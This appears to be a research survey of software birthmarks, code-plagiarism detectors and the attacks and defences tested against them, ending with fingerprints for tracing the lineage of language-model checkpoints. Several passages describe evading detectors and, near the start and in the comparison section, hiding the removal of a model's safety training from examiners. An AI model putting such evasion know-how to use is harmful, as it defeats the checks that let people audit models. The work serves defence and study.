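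Both positive results require the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Someone removing safety training chooses which requests to unlock, so the guarantees don't carry over directly. Both results also concern a defender who monitors a model in use and sees the trigger when it arrives, but an examiner checking a checkpoint before deployment has no such input.

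## Software birthmarks tested against ordinary obfuscators

Ideal obfuscators are still far too slow to use, so anyone who wants to disguise a stolen program must use cruder tools, which rename variables, reorder instructions, split classes or insert branches that never run. For more than twenty years, researchers have tested birthmarks by running such tools on a program and measuring how much the result still resembles the original.

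Most of these obfuscators were built to stop people from reading code, not to defeat a particular birthmark. A high score after obfuscation shows that the birthmark is resilient to that tool on that program, but it is only weak evidence of resilience to a tool built to defeat it. *Replacement attacks on behavior based software birthmark* describes an attack designed to defeat a birthmark that existing obfuscators could not disturb.

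### Short sequences of instructions

A compiled Java program is a list of simple instructions. Each has an opcode, a code for the operation it performs, such as adding two numbers or storing a result. The k-gram birthmark of Myles and Collberg is the set of all distinct sequences of k consecutive opcodes in the program. Suppose a program p consists of

load, load, add, store, return.

With k = 2, its birthmark has four members: (load, load), (load, add), (add, store) and (store, return). A copier could insert two instructions after the addition, one that duplicates the result and one that deletes the duplicate. The disguised program q is then

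load, load, add, duplicate, delete, store, return.

It behaves exactly as before, but (add, store) has disappeared from its birthmark. The similarity score is the share of the original's k-grams that also occur in the suspect program, a measure called containment:

s(p, q) = |f(p) ∩ f(q)| / |f(p)| × 100.

Here the score is 75%. A thief can't lower it by adding unrelated code around the stolen program. The formula can give a different score depending on which program is treated as the original, so an examiner who doesn't know which came first takes the higher of the two.

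The same disguise leaves the score at 100% when k = 1 but cuts it to 33% when k = 3 and to zero when k = 4, because an insertion breaks every sequence that spans it. Longer sequences are therefore less resilient, but they are also more distinctive. In 222 Java programs downloaded from the internet, Myles and Collberg found 197 different opcodes and 310,659 different four-opcode sequences.

To measure credibility, Myles and Collberg grouped the 222 programs into 111 pairs and compared the two programs in each. Even at k = 8, five pairs scored above 60%. They found that one of these pairs was the same program twice and the other four were each two versions of one program. The remaining 106 pairs scored below 55% at k = 4 and no more than 40% at k = 5. Raising k further did not lower that maximum.

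To measure resilience, Myles and Collberg obfuscated one of the 222 programs, Conzilla, a 524-class tool for organising electronic information. After obfuscation with Codeshield, the similarity was still 100% for every k they tried. With Smokescreen, it was 93% at k = 2 and fell to 62% at k = 8. Of the 33 techniques in SandMark, a research toolkit, 25 left the similarity at 80% or higher. They settled on k = 4 or 5 as the best compromise.

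They picked that value after seeing the results, and all the resilience figures come from a single program. Still, at k = 5, four SandMark techniques applied in succession left a score of 65%, well above the 40% ceiling for unrelated pairs.

The four older birthmarks of Tamada and colleagues did much worse on the same obfuscated copies of Conzilla. These birthmarks record the starting values of a program's variables, the order of its calls to well-known methods, its inheritance structure (which classes extend which), and the well-known classes it uses.

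| Disguise | 5-grams | All four combined | Classes used | Inheritance | Method calls | Starting values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeshield | 100% | 5% | 40% | 23% | 2% | 1% |
| SandMark, three techniques | 84% | 49% | 100% | 89% | 31% | 80% |
| Smokescreen | 74% | 7% | 100% | 25% | 2% | 1% |
| SandMark, four other techniques | 65% | 1% | 6% | 9% | 0% | 3% |

One birthmark is the list of classes a program uses. Four automatic obfuscation techniques together cut its score to 6%, although two obfuscations left it unchanged. The list had seemed hard to change without rewriting the program.

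The comparison was somewhat unfair to Tamada and colleagues, who designed their birthmarks to compare one class with another. Myles and Collberg applied them to whole programs without matching the classes by hand, and they accept that the birthmarks might do better with such matching. Three of the four birthmarks depend on the order of items in a file, so rearranging the file lowers the score. Myles and Collberg also combined the four with the 5-grams, but the combination scored between 21% and 75%, worse than the 5-grams alone for every disguise.

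### Recording what a program does

Obfuscators change code much more than they change what the code does. A dynamic birthmark is therefore a record of how the program behaves when run on a chosen input.

The earliest was the whole-program-path birthmark, which Myles and Collberg (2004), in *Detecting Software Theft via Whole Program Path Birthmarks*, built from a program's control flow, the route it takes through its own code. They number every possible step from one block of code to the next and record the numbers as the program runs. For a program with a loop, the record might be

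1 2347 2347 2567 2567 8.

A compression algorithm replaces each repeated stretch with a symbol, giving 1 A A B B 8. The birthmark keeps only the pattern of the symbols and discards the numbers, which an obfuscator could easily change. The similarity score is the share of the original's pattern that also occurs in the suspect's.

Myles and Collberg tested this birthmark on a small Java program that counts words. They disguised the program with 31 SandMark techniques, one at a time, and with Codeshield, Smokescreen and the commercial obfuscator Zelix KlassMaster. The score was 100% every time, including in three trials in which an obfuscator destroyed an embedded mark. They knew of two weaknesses. The pattern would change if someone wrote out the rounds of a loop one after another, or replaced calls to a shared helper method with copies of its code.

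They tested three birthmarks by Tamada and colleagues more harshly. For each one, they looked for SandMark techniques that lowered the score and then applied those techniques together. The score fell to 0% for the birthmark based on starting values, 1% for method calls and 52% for classes used. This is already a mild form of adaptive attack, since they used only off-the-shelf techniques but chose which ones to combine based on the measured score.

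Schuler, Dallmeier and Lindig, in *A Dynamic Birthmark for Java*, looked instead at how a program uses Java's standard library, which most Java programs rely on for basic objects such as lists and stacks. An obfuscator can rename and rearrange the program's own methods, but the program must still call the library's methods by their real names. The researchers recorded the calls that each library object received and collected every sequence of five calls. When the XML parser Xerces ran, for example, one of its stacks received the calls size, push, push, isEmpty and pop. None of the five other parsers they examined produced that sequence.

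If A and B are the two programs' sets of sequences, their similarity is

s(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Schuler and colleagues treated a score of 0.8 or more as a copy, 0.2 or less as independent work, and anything in between as inconclusive.

Schuler and colleagues tested six programs that read PNG images and six XML parsers. This was a tougher test of credibility than the 111 pairs, because programs that do the same job are harder to tell apart than randomly chosen ones. Only eight SandMark techniques were stable enough to work on all twelve programs. The researchers applied each one separately, then all eight in succession, and also used Zelix. In the tables that Saarland University published for the project, every disguised program scores 0.99 or 1.00 against its original, while no two independent programs score above 0.25. The scores of 0.99 came from two image readers that run several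 threads (streams of instructions executed side by side). Those two also scored 0.99 when the researchers compared two runs of the same unmodified program.

Schuler and colleagues then compared the two dynamic birthmarks on Sixlegs, an image reader with 39 classes, after disguising it with Zelix. The API birthmark scored 1.0 and the whole-program-path birthmark scored 0.08. Zelix had left the whole-program-path birthmark at 100% on the word counter, so a perfect result on that small program did not predict the result on Sixlegs. Sixlegs is also only one program, and the researchers chose it because the available whole-program-path software couldn't handle anything larger.

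### What it would cost to fool the API birthmark

Schuler and colleagues did not build an attack of their own, but they listed the countermeasures they would expect if the birthmark became popular.

The simplest attack is to create library objects that the program doesn't need and call their methods, which adds new sequences to the set. If the original has *a* sequences and the thief adds *n* new ones, the similarity becomes *a*/(*a* + *n*). Once *n* exceeds *a*/4, the similarity drops below 0.8 and the result is inconclusive. Reaching 0.2, where the examiner would conclude that the programs were independent, takes *n* = 4*a*, sixteen times as many new sequences. Neither would work against the containment formula, because all the original sequences are still there.

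A subtler approach is to insert harmless calls into existing sequences, such as a call that only reads a value or a pair of calls that cancel out. In 2007 there was no automatic way to find harmless calls in large programs. Schuler and colleagues add that if there were one, the examiner could also use it to exclude those calls from the birthmark.

The thief could also copy parts of the standard library into the program and obfuscate those too, which would leave fewer recognisable calls to record. The program would then be larger, would miss later improvements to the library and might not run on other versions of Java.

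All of these countermeasures add code and running time, and the more sophisticated ones need manual work. Schuler and colleagues argue that this work reduces what the thief gains by stealing the program. The argument is reasonable for a cheap program and a thief working alone, but weaker when the program is valuable. It is weaker still once somebody automates the work, because later thieves can then use the tool with almost no effort.

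### Instructions that depend on the input

The API birthmark works only for Java. In *Software Plagiarism Detection with Birthmarks based on Dynamic Key Instruction Sequences*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues wanted a birthmark that would work for compiled programs in any language. Recording every instruction a program executes worked poorly. Versions of the compression program gzip built from the same source code with different compilers had an average similarity of only 0.397, while two different checksum programs, md5sum and cksum, scored 0.9, mainly because both spent much of their time in the same system libraries.

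Tian and colleagues' birthmark, DYKIS, uses only "key instructions", which compute new values rather than just move existing ones, and which use data that come from the program's input. They find these instructions by labelling the input and following the labels through memory as the program runs. DYKIS counts how often each sequence of k key opcodes occurs, and the score is the cosine similarity between two programs' counts. Tian and colleagues took a score of 0.75 or more to mean copying and 0.25 or less to mean independence. For gzip, keeping only key instructions raised the average similarity between versions built with different compilers to 0.899.

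They measured the trade-off between credibility and resilience over a much wider range of k than Myles and Collberg had. The table gives average similarities. The copies are versions of the same program compiled in different ways.

| Pairs compared | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.983 | 0.962 | 0.938 | 0.874 | 0.790 | 0.722 |
| Independent programs of the same kind | 0.450 | 0.214 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.088 |
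| Independent programs of different kinds | 0.523 | 0.183 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.024 |

Tian and colleagues used sequences of length k = 4 because independent programs already score low at that length. Longer sequences lower those scores only slightly, but they keep lowering the scores of copies.

Tian and colleagues tested 342 versions of 28 programs. SandMark's 39 techniques, applied singly to seven Java programs, produced only one score below 0.75 (0.738). The researchers then made up to eight more heavily obfuscated versions of each program by combining SandMark techniques or by turning on as many features as possible in six other obfuscators. Two of these scored 0.592 and 0.599, and all the others scored above 0.89. A tool that obfuscates finished executables made three programs between 18 and 94 times larger, but the scores stayed at 0.778 or higher. Packers, which compress or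 encrypt a program until it runs, had little effect because the birthmark comes from the running program.

Tian and colleagues had to discard every obfuscated version that failed to compile or gave wrong outputs, because a broken program isn't a useful copy. For one program, Avrora, only 9 of the 39 SandMark techniques produced a working version. A copier willing to repair a broken version by hand could use techniques that the experiment didn't measure.

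The birthmark was less successful at telling apart programs that compute the same thing. Two implementations of the MD5 checksum, one in md5sum and one in the OpenSSL library, scored 0.927, while two builds of the compression program bzip2, made from identical source code with different compilers, scored only 0.796. Any threshold low enough to identify the bzip2 pair as copies would also misidentify the MD5 pair. This fits the theory of obfuscation, which suggests that the more closely a birthmark follows what a program computes, the less it can show about who wrote it. Two image viewers also scored high, at 0.930, because most of their work takes place in image libraries that both use.

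Tian and colleagues also considered attacks on DYKIS. If a program copies an input value by comparing it with every possible value in turn, the labels can get lost, and instructions that should count as key no longer do. They expected better tracking methods to fix this. They worried less about a copier adding junk instructions, arguing that junk can't be key without changing the program's logic. But an instruction that adds two input values and discards the sum meets both parts of their definition without changing the program's output. SandMark and the executable obfuscator do insert junk, but neither was designed to insert this kind.

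### When the program itself varies

Dynamic birthmarks assume that a program behaves the same way each time it receives the same input. Programs with several threads often don't, because the operating system can run the threads in a different order each time. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Reviving Sequential Program Birthmarking for Multithreaded Software Plagiarism Detection*, ran a small test program repeatedly without changing it. The similarity between runs, measured with DYKIS, fell from 1.000 with one thread to 0.471 with eight. A birthmark made from calls to the operating system gave 0.469 with eight threads.

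The order of events within a single thread is much more stable, so Tian and colleagues split each recording by thread before extracting the short sequences, and call the result a thread-oblivious birthmark. They tested it on 418 versions of 35 programs, using different compilers, obfuscators and thread-scheduling rules, and a packer. With cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.25, the thread-oblivious version of the system-call birthmark correctly classified 95% of copies and 93% of independent pairs. The original version correctly classified only 37% of copies, but 97% of independent pairs.

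Those figures come from comparing the least similar runs of each pair of programs. Tian and colleagues also compared the most similar runs, which makes unrelated programs look more alike too. The original birthmark then recognised 58% of copies but cleared only 84% of independent pairs. The thread-oblivious version recognised no more copies than before, and the share of independent pairs it cleared fell to 80%.

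They also retested the API birthmark on 149 disguised versions of four multithreaded Java programs. With the formula Schuler and colleagues used, scores averaged 0.963, but the lowest was 0.470, far below anything in the original tests. Splitting the recordings by thread raised the lowest score to at most 0.618, so thread timing probably explains some of the drop, but not all.

### Whole projects and rewriting by language models

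Recent birthmark research has gone back to static k-grams, which are cheap enough to extract from large collections of code. For their comparison of whole projects, Fedorov and colleagues used 35 open-source Java projects in ten categories, with four versions of each. Two versions of one project counted as reuse, and two different projects in the same category counted as independent. If r is the share of reused pairs that a method recognises and c is the share of independent pairs that it clears, its overall score is the harmonic mean

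H = 2 / (1/r + 1/c).

This lowers the score of a method that does well on only one of the two. For example, a method that recognises every reused pair but only half of the independent pairs scores 0.67.

Fedorov and colleagues' method finds the best match for each file in the other project, gives larger files more weight and averages only the top 1% of matches. It scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.81 for an older method that averages the best matches of all the files in one project. Without the weighting, the top 1% consisted largely of small generic files that resembled each other by accident, and the typical result was worse than random guessing. Accuracy stopped improving at about k = 4, much as in the earlier studies. The scores are upper limits because Fedorov and colleagues chose the best threshold for each category after the fact. They tested only the ordinary changes that developers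 make between releases, not obfuscation.

Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, tested a much stronger disguise. They asked three language models (ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5) to change the syntax, format and structure of 352 Java source files but not what the code did. They then compiled the rewrites, excluded those that failed to compile (between 10 and 54 for each model), and compared k-grams. Compiling is a weaker check than the one Tian and colleagues used, because a program can compile and still give wrong answers.

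The birthmark remained fairly effective. Excluding the worst-performing settings, the harmonic mean averaged 0.93 for rewrites by DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models and 0.86 for those by OpenAI's. These are again best-case figures, because the thresholds were chosen after the fact. OpenAI's model disguised the code better than the others and also had the fewest compilation failures. The best sequence lengths were k = 2 and k = 3, shorter than in the earlier studies, as one would expect if rewriting breaks up more of the code than an ordinary obfuscator does.

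The instruction to the models did not mention birthmarks, and the models had no similarity score to work against, so they are closer to a powerful ordinary obfuscator than to an adaptive adversary. But they do undercut Schuler and colleagues' assumption that sophisticated disguises need a programmer's time, because a single fixed instruction was enough to restructure hundreds of files.

The two 2026 studies also got opposite results for edit distance, which compares k-gram sequences by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. It was the best of six measures for recognising later versions of a project, but by far the worst on code that language models had rewritten, where it averaged 0.276. The Dice index, which depends on how many k-grams two programs share but not on their order, averaged 0.946 on the rewritten code. Edit distance may have done worse there partly because that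 study compares single files rather than projects. But developers also usually leave most of a file in order when they revise it, while a language model told to change its structure does not. An examiner who chose a measure by testing it on ordinary revisions could easily pick one that fails on deliberately disguised code.

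## Code-plagiarism detectors against attacks built for them

The best-documented contest between similarity detectors and people who know how those detectors work is in university programming courses. Instructors check assignments with tools whose methods are public, and researchers have published attacks on those tools, defences against the attacks, and measurements of both.

The two most widely used tools are Moss, a free web service from Stanford University, and JPlag, an open-source program from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Each compares every pair of submissions in a class and ranks the pairs by similarity. An instructor then decides whether anyone copied. For years, instructors assumed that a student who could fool such a tool could program well enough to do the assignment.

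### How Moss and JPlag compare programs

Both tools first convert a program into tokens, which represent its basic elements without their spacing, comments or names. Devore-McDonald and Berger (2020), in *Mossad*, explain Moss with a two-line C program that sets a variable to zero and returns it. Its tokens are

type, name, equals, number, semicolon, return, name, semicolon.

Moss computes a numerical hash from every run of k consecutive tokens, much as the k-gram birthmark uses runs of opcodes. With k = 3, the six hashes might be

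30, 15, 56, 83, 71, 10.

Moss keeps only some of these hashes, using a method called winnowing. It slides a window along the list and keeps the smallest hash in the window at each position, skipping repeats. With a window of three hashes, it keeps 15, 56 and 10. If two programs share a run of t tokens (here, 5), a window of t − k + 1 hashes guarantees that they share at least one kept hash.

Now suppose a copier inserts an unused variable between the two lines. The hashes become

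30, 15, 56, 12, 45, 39, 97, 62, 80, 71, 10,

and Moss keeps 15, 12, 39, 62 and 10. Only 15 and 10 still match the original. The hash 56 drops out even though its three tokens are intact, because the smaller value 12 now appears next to it. One harmless line has therefore removed a third of the original's fingerprint.

JPlag compares the token sequences directly. It finds the longest runs that two programs share, discards any below a minimum length, and calculates what share of the two programs the remaining matches cover. The minimum stops unrelated programs from matching on short, common fragments, but it also lets a copier hide shared code by breaking it into runs that are too short to count. In *Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging*, Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues give an example in which a copier adds an unused variable to a nine-token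 program and rewrites its loop. The two versions still share runs of two, three and three tokens. With a minimum of four, JPlag discards all three, and the similarity falls from 100% to 0%.

Researchers usually sort copied code, or clones, into four types.

| Clone type | How the copy differs | Effect on Moss and JPlag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing and comments | None |
| 2 | Also names, data types or constants | Usually none |
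| 3 | Also added, removed or changed statements | Matches break into shorter pieces |
| 4 | Different code with the same behaviour | Few matches or none |

Devore-McDonald and Berger confirmed the first two rows for Moss on 30 student files. Changing comments and names left the scores the same, and rearranging whole functions never lowered a score below 85%. The attacks below produce clones of the third type, or clones partway between the third and fourth. Sağlam and colleagues concede that at the far end of the fourth type, neither a person nor a tool can reliably distinguish a copy from independent work.

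### Early warnings

In *Cheating Cheating Detectors*, Collberg, Myles and Stepp (2004) compiled a small Java program and then decompiled it, turning the compiled instructions back into source code. This was enough to defeat Moss, which found no similarity between the result and the original.

They also tried seven other changes, including several from SandMark, the obfuscation toolkit used in the birthmark studies. Moss detected only one of the resulting copies, with a score of 98%. In that copy, they had swapped the words within names, so that removeElement became elementRemove. Many of the others still contained long passages that a person would quickly recognise.

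Most of the unrecognised copies had also been through the decompiler, so the experiment doesn't show how much SandMark's own changes contributed. The test program was only one short class, and small programs need few changes to lose all their matches. Collberg and colleagues pointed out that a student could use Moss itself to check whether a disguise was good enough, and predicted a game of cat and mouse.

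### Mossad

Devore-McDonald and Berger automated this idea in 2020. Their tool, Mossad, randomly inserts statements that don't change what a program does, such as assignments to unused variables. After each insertion, it checks that an optimising compiler still produces identical machine code. It repeats this until the detector's score falls to a chosen target.

They tested Mossad on three C assignments, each with 120 or 135 student solutions. They set the target Moss score at 25%, just below both the average for the student pairs that Moss listed as most similar and the 30% at which instructors in their survey typically became suspicious. They disguised five solutions per assignment and compared them with the whole class.

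| Detector | Average score with Mossad copies | Highest score with Mossad copies | Average score between student programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 15.4% | 24% | 26.2% |
| JPlag | 1.1% | 38% | 28.2% |
| Sherlock | 6.2% | 61% | 24.1% |
| Fett | 5.9% | 37.6% | 45% |

In the JPlag test, Mossad used JPlag's scores to guide its search. The researchers reused copies made with Mossad to test Sherlock, another token-based tool, and Fett, which compares programs by their grammatical structure. Those copies usually scored low on these detectors too, so an attacker may not need access to the exact detector an examiner uses.

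For the slowest assignment, 95% of runs finished within seven and a half minutes. Because the insertions are random, Mossad can also make many different copies of a program. The researchers made 30 copies of each of five programs, and no two copies of the same program scored above 27%.

Two simpler versions of the attack never queried Moss and relied only on knowledge of its algorithm. Their copies had average Moss scores of 16.7% and 19.6%, not much worse than the full version, although some exceeded the 25% target. Access to the score helped more when the goal was to make many copies that did not match each other. For that goal, the simpler random version produced pairs scoring as high as 46%.

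Ordinary obfuscators were much less reliable. The best one Devore-McDonald and Berger tried left about a quarter of its copies with scores between 40% and 98%, and its output was plainly unreadable. This supports the earlier suspicion that testing a detector with ordinary obfuscators can make it look much safer than it is.

The researchers also asked 30 doctoral students training as teaching assistants to grade a mixture of real student code, Mossad copies and obfuscated code. Each had 20 minutes for ten assignments. Mossad's copies received nearly the same marks as real student code, differing by 0.15 standard deviations for design and 0.11 for readability. For obfuscated code, the differences were 1.7 and 1.1. None of the graders reported anything suspicious about the Mossad copies. However, they were judging quality, not comparing suspected copies with their originals, so the study shows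 only that the copies can pass routine grading.

### Removing the inserted statements

The first of three defences from Karlsruhe is designed to undo the disguise before JPlag compares the programs. *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization* (Sağlam, Brödel and colleagues, 2024) adapts the program dependence graph, a diagram of which statements use values that others produce. The method labels each token with the variables it reads and writes, and marks statements that have a visible effect, such as printing a result. It removes every statement that cannot influence a visible effect, then puts statements that don't depend on each other into a standard order.

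They tested it on four sets of student Java programs. Mossad-style insertions lowered the average similarity between copy and original to less than 25% in every set. The defence raised it above 99% in three sets and above 96% in the fourth, which contained much larger programs. When they reordered statements before inserting new ones, the defence raised the average from below 20% to above 95%. The median and average scores between unrelated programs shifted by less than 2 percentage points.

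This defence is unusually well matched to Mossad, because Mossad accepts only insertions that a compiler can remove, and the defence removes the same kind of code. Devore-McDonald and Berger had already pointed out that a better test of whether two programs are equivalent would let an attacker make a wider range of changes. For example, an inserted calculation might feed into the printed result without altering it, and it would then count as useful in the graph.

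Sağlam and colleagues tested insertion, reordering and a combination of the two, but no attack designed to evade the graph. They were also unsure how well the graph would handle rewriting by language models or attacks that restructure larger parts of a program, such as replacing one kind of loop with another.

### Merging interrupted matches

Subsequence merging, the second defence, works without analysing the code's meaning. It joins matching runs of tokens that appear in the same order in both programs with only a few unmatched tokens between them. In the nine-token example, joining the first two runs gives a match of five tokens, which exceeds the minimum of four and raises the similarity from 0% to 58.8%. Joining the third run as well restores it to 100%.

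Sağlam and colleagues chose the limits for merging by trying many settings on student programs. Each run must have at least two tokens, and the gap can have at most six. They then tested the method on five sets of Java and C++ programs.

- After Mossad-style insertions, the median similarity between copies and originals rose by 16 to 39 percentage points.
- When they randomly changed a quarter of the tokens, it rose by 30 to 44 points. This simulated a heavy disguise but did not produce working programs.
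- After GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had rewritten the programs, it rose by only 6 to 19 points.

The median for unrelated programs rose by 2 or 3 points in four of the sets. In the set with the shortest programs it rose by about 9 points, perhaps because short programs have less room to differ.

The argument for this defence is that every successful attack has to break up matching runs, so a method that repairs them should also help against attacks nobody has invented yet. That is plausible, and the results cover more kinds of change than those for the first defence. But the limits on merging are also published in the paper, and an attacker who knew them could focus on making gaps too wide to merge across. The study doesn't test this.

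### Undoing changes to the program's structure

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing its behaviour, for example by replacing a for-loop with a while-loop. It can alter statements that the program needs, so removing useless ones does not undo it. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) presents a third defence, Nocte, which converts different versions of the same structure into one standard form. Nocte represents each program as a graph of its syntax, order of execution and dependencies, and applies 14 transformations. One turns all for-loops into while-loops, and another replaces a variable used only once with the value assigned to it. Nocte also removes useless statements and reorders independent ones, much as the first defence does.

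Maisch and colleagues compared all three defences on 540 disguised or generated Java programs. The table gives the range of Cliff's delta across their sets of programs. Delta is the chance that a random JPlag score with the defence is higher than a random score without it, minus the chance that it is lower. A value of 1 means that every score with the defence is higher than every score without it, and 0 means no overall shift. An ideal defence would score 1 in the first three rows and 0 in the last.

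| Pairs compared | Removing statements | Merging matches | Nocte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with inserted statements | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Refactored copies | −0.06 to −0.01 | 0.35 to 0.53 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Copies rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.11 to 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Unrelated programs | −0.03 to 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.24 |

Nocte almost completely reversed the refactoring attack. The median similarity of refactored copies was 76 to 92 percentage points above that of unrelated programs, compared with 23 to 39 points when merging was the only defence. However, the attack used only kinds of refactoring that Nocte can address. Maisch and colleagues wrote the attack and the defence with separate software, which guards against the defence merely recognising quirks of one tool. This doesn't test refactorings outside their list of fourteen, which they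 acknowledge may still work.

None of the defences helped much against rewriting by GPT-4. The model sometimes changed the algorithm or called different library functions, and these changes are hard to undo with a list of small structural edits. But GPT-4's copies were often less well disguised to begin with. In one set of programs, they had a median similarity of 60.8% to their originals without any defence, compared with 19.6% for copies disguised by insertion and 18.2% for those disguised by refactoring. GPT-4 also sometimes produced code that didn't compile. Newer models are far better programmers, so these results probably understate the problem.

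Sağlam (2025), in *Mitigating Automated Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detection Systems*, reports improvements against nine kinds of disguise and "complete immunity" in some cases, though that immunity applies only to the disguises tested. Of this work, an experiment by Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, comes closest to testing an informed attacker. They use a generator that stops when its copy's similarity score falls below a threshold, and compare how long it runs and how many lines it inserts with the defences on and off. This is a harder test than reusing old copies, but an attacker who understood the defence could also change tactics and stop relying on insertions.

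### Comparing compiled programs

Compiling code before comparing it can also be a defence, because the compiler discards many differences in the source code. Devore-McDonald and Berger compiled the student submissions with heavy optimisation and ran Moss on the resulting assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. This removed Mossad's insertions in all three assignments. But it also produced false matches, because compilers add similar instructions at the beginning and end of every function.

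Compilers also create differences, as the DYKIS experiments with gzip showed. *Java Bytecode Normalization for Code Similarity Analysis (Artifact)* (2024) describes how different compilation environments can produce significantly different bytecode, the compiled form of Java. A tool called jNorm removes much of the difference by converting the bytecode to a more standard form.

These differences can arise unintentionally when two people use different compilers. A copier who controls how a program is built could choose the compiler that lowers the score most, without changing the source code. jNorm's success with ordinary variation is encouraging, but it does not establish how well the tool would work against someone who chose a compiler for that purpose.

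### The cost of ignoring more differences

Each defence makes the detector ignore another class of differences. Moss and JPlag ignore names, the first defence ignores useless statements and the order of independent ones, merging ignores short gaps, and Nocte ignores certain choices of structure. An attacker must then find a change that the detector still detects. This usually gets harder with each defence, because a useless statement can go almost anywhere, while a particular refactoring works only where the code has the right form. Replacing the whole algorithm used to require about as much skill as doing the assignment.

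This is progress for the defenders even though no defence stops every attack, because a student who wants to save time may not bother with a disguise that takes a lot of work. But language models reduce that work, as they do for attacks on birthmarks.

The defences also make scores less credible by raising them for unrelated programs. In the comparison by Maisch and colleagues, Nocte raised these scores more than the two earlier defences did. The trend is not perfectly regular, since merging had a delta of 0.24 for unrelated programs in its own study, which pooled its data differently. These increases were small compared with the gains on disguised copies, so the defences still made copies easier to find overall. But even a small increase matters in a large class, because 626 students produce 195,625 pairs of programs, nearly all of them innocent.

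Devore-McDonald and Berger found a more extreme case with SourcererCC, a tool for finding duplicated code in large collections. It reported the disguised copies as near matches, but also nearly every other file in the class.

This problem is especially severe for student assignments, because every correct solution does roughly the same thing. A detector that compared only behaviour would treat the whole class's work as copied, much as the obfuscation theorems imply for programs with identical functions. Independently trained language models never agree so completely, so a model fingerprint can ignore more differences and still be credible.

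### How far the comparison with models holds

Examiners of model checkpoints can learn from this history that publishing a detector encourages attacks on its exact weakness, and that a defence tested only on existing attacks may fail against the next one. But three differences limit how far these results apply to checkpoints.

Plagiarized code has to keep working, which restricts the changes a plagiarist can make. Mossad can prove that an insertion is harmless by comparing compiled programs, and an instructor can run a submission against tests. Language models have no equally clear standard of correctness. Someone who modifies a model may accept slightly worse answers, and an examiner may find it hard to tell that loss from the effects of quantization or ordinary fine-tuning.

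People can also read code, and the graders marked obfuscated programs down sharply, so a plagiarist has to keep the disguise natural. Nobody can read billions of weights this way. An examiner might notice an unusual architecture but could miss a strange pattern in the weights unless someone had built a test for it.

The most important difference is the adversary's goal. A plagiarist needs a low similarity score and can get it with almost any kind of change to the program. In the tests of the first defence, adding more useless statements either lowered JPlag's score without the defence or left it unchanged. A thief hiding a stolen model has much the same goal, so Mossad is a fairly direct warning for lineage tests.

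Someone hiding the removal of safety training has the opposite aim, which is to keep the score close to the original's. That may be harder than lowering it, but the plagiarism studies provide no evidence about how hard it is. Defences like those for JPlag could help this adversary, because each additional kind of change that a detector ignores is another way to hide the removal.

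## Model fingerprints under ordinary changes and simple disguises

Most experiments on lineage tests use models modified for ordinary reasons, such as adding medical knowledge or shrinking the model to run on cheaper hardware. Researchers often add simple disguises too, such as reordering a model's units. None of these changes targets the fingerprint under test, a limit these experiments share with tests of software birthmarks against off-the-shelf obfuscators.

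HuRef (2024), an early fingerprint for large language models, relies on the observation that fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a model's weights, treated as one long vector. Its simplest version takes the cosine similarity of two models' vectors. In figures that Zhang and colleagues compiled, Llama2-7B scored above 0.99 against Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from it, but only 0.01 against CodeLlama, a version trained on a further 500 billion tokens (word-pieces). Reordering a model's units also defeats this version. Another version compares products of weights that reordering does not change, but CodeLlama still scored only 0.26.

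### Matching the weights before comparing them

AWM, the method of Zeng and colleagues, undoes the likely disguise before comparing two models. Stacking a model's word embeddings gives a table with one row per word-piece and one column per coordinate. AWM compares models A and B in five steps.

1. Keep only the rows for word-pieces that both models' vocabularies contain. About 100 shared word-pieces are enough.
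2. For every column k of A and every column l of B, compute their cosine similarity, C(k, l).
3. Find the one-to-one matching of columns that makes the total of |C| as large as possible. This is an assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs, and a standard algorithm solves it exactly.
4. Wherever a matched pair has a negative similarity, flip the sign of that column.
5. Apply the same reordering and sign flips to A's query and key matrices. Compare them with B's using centered kernel alignment (CKA), and average the results over all layers.

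For example, if a column of A has similarities of 0.02, −0.99 and 0.01 with three columns of B, the method will normally match it to the second and flip its sign.

CKA compares two matrices X and Y through XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which record how similar each matrix's rows are to one another. If someone rotates X by an orthogonal matrix U, then

(XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ,

so the examiner doesn't need to work out which rotation they used. The ordinary CKA formula tends to overstate the similarity of unrelated matrices, and Zeng and colleagues use a corrected one. With the correction, fine-tuned models scored about 356 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. Without it, they scored only about 18 above.

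The method uses the embeddings to find the matching, then computes the score from other weights. This is a sensible safeguard, because a matching that happens to fit two unrelated sets of embeddings will not by itself make the query and key matrices agree.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 pairs of a parent and a model derived from it, ten for each of six kinds of further training:

- fine-tuning on chosen examples
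- continued pre-training, on up to 5.5 trillion tokens
- reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers
- multimodal extension, which adds images or sound
- pruning
- upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a "mixture of experts" that uses only some of its parts for each word-piece.

The comparison also included 90 unrelated pairs. Every derived pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, so the AUROC was 1. Sixteen derivatives of Llama 2 scored between 96.6% and 99.99% against their parents, while no unrelated pair exceeded 1.5%. Reordering, sign flips, rescaling and rotation each left the score at 100% for all five models tested.

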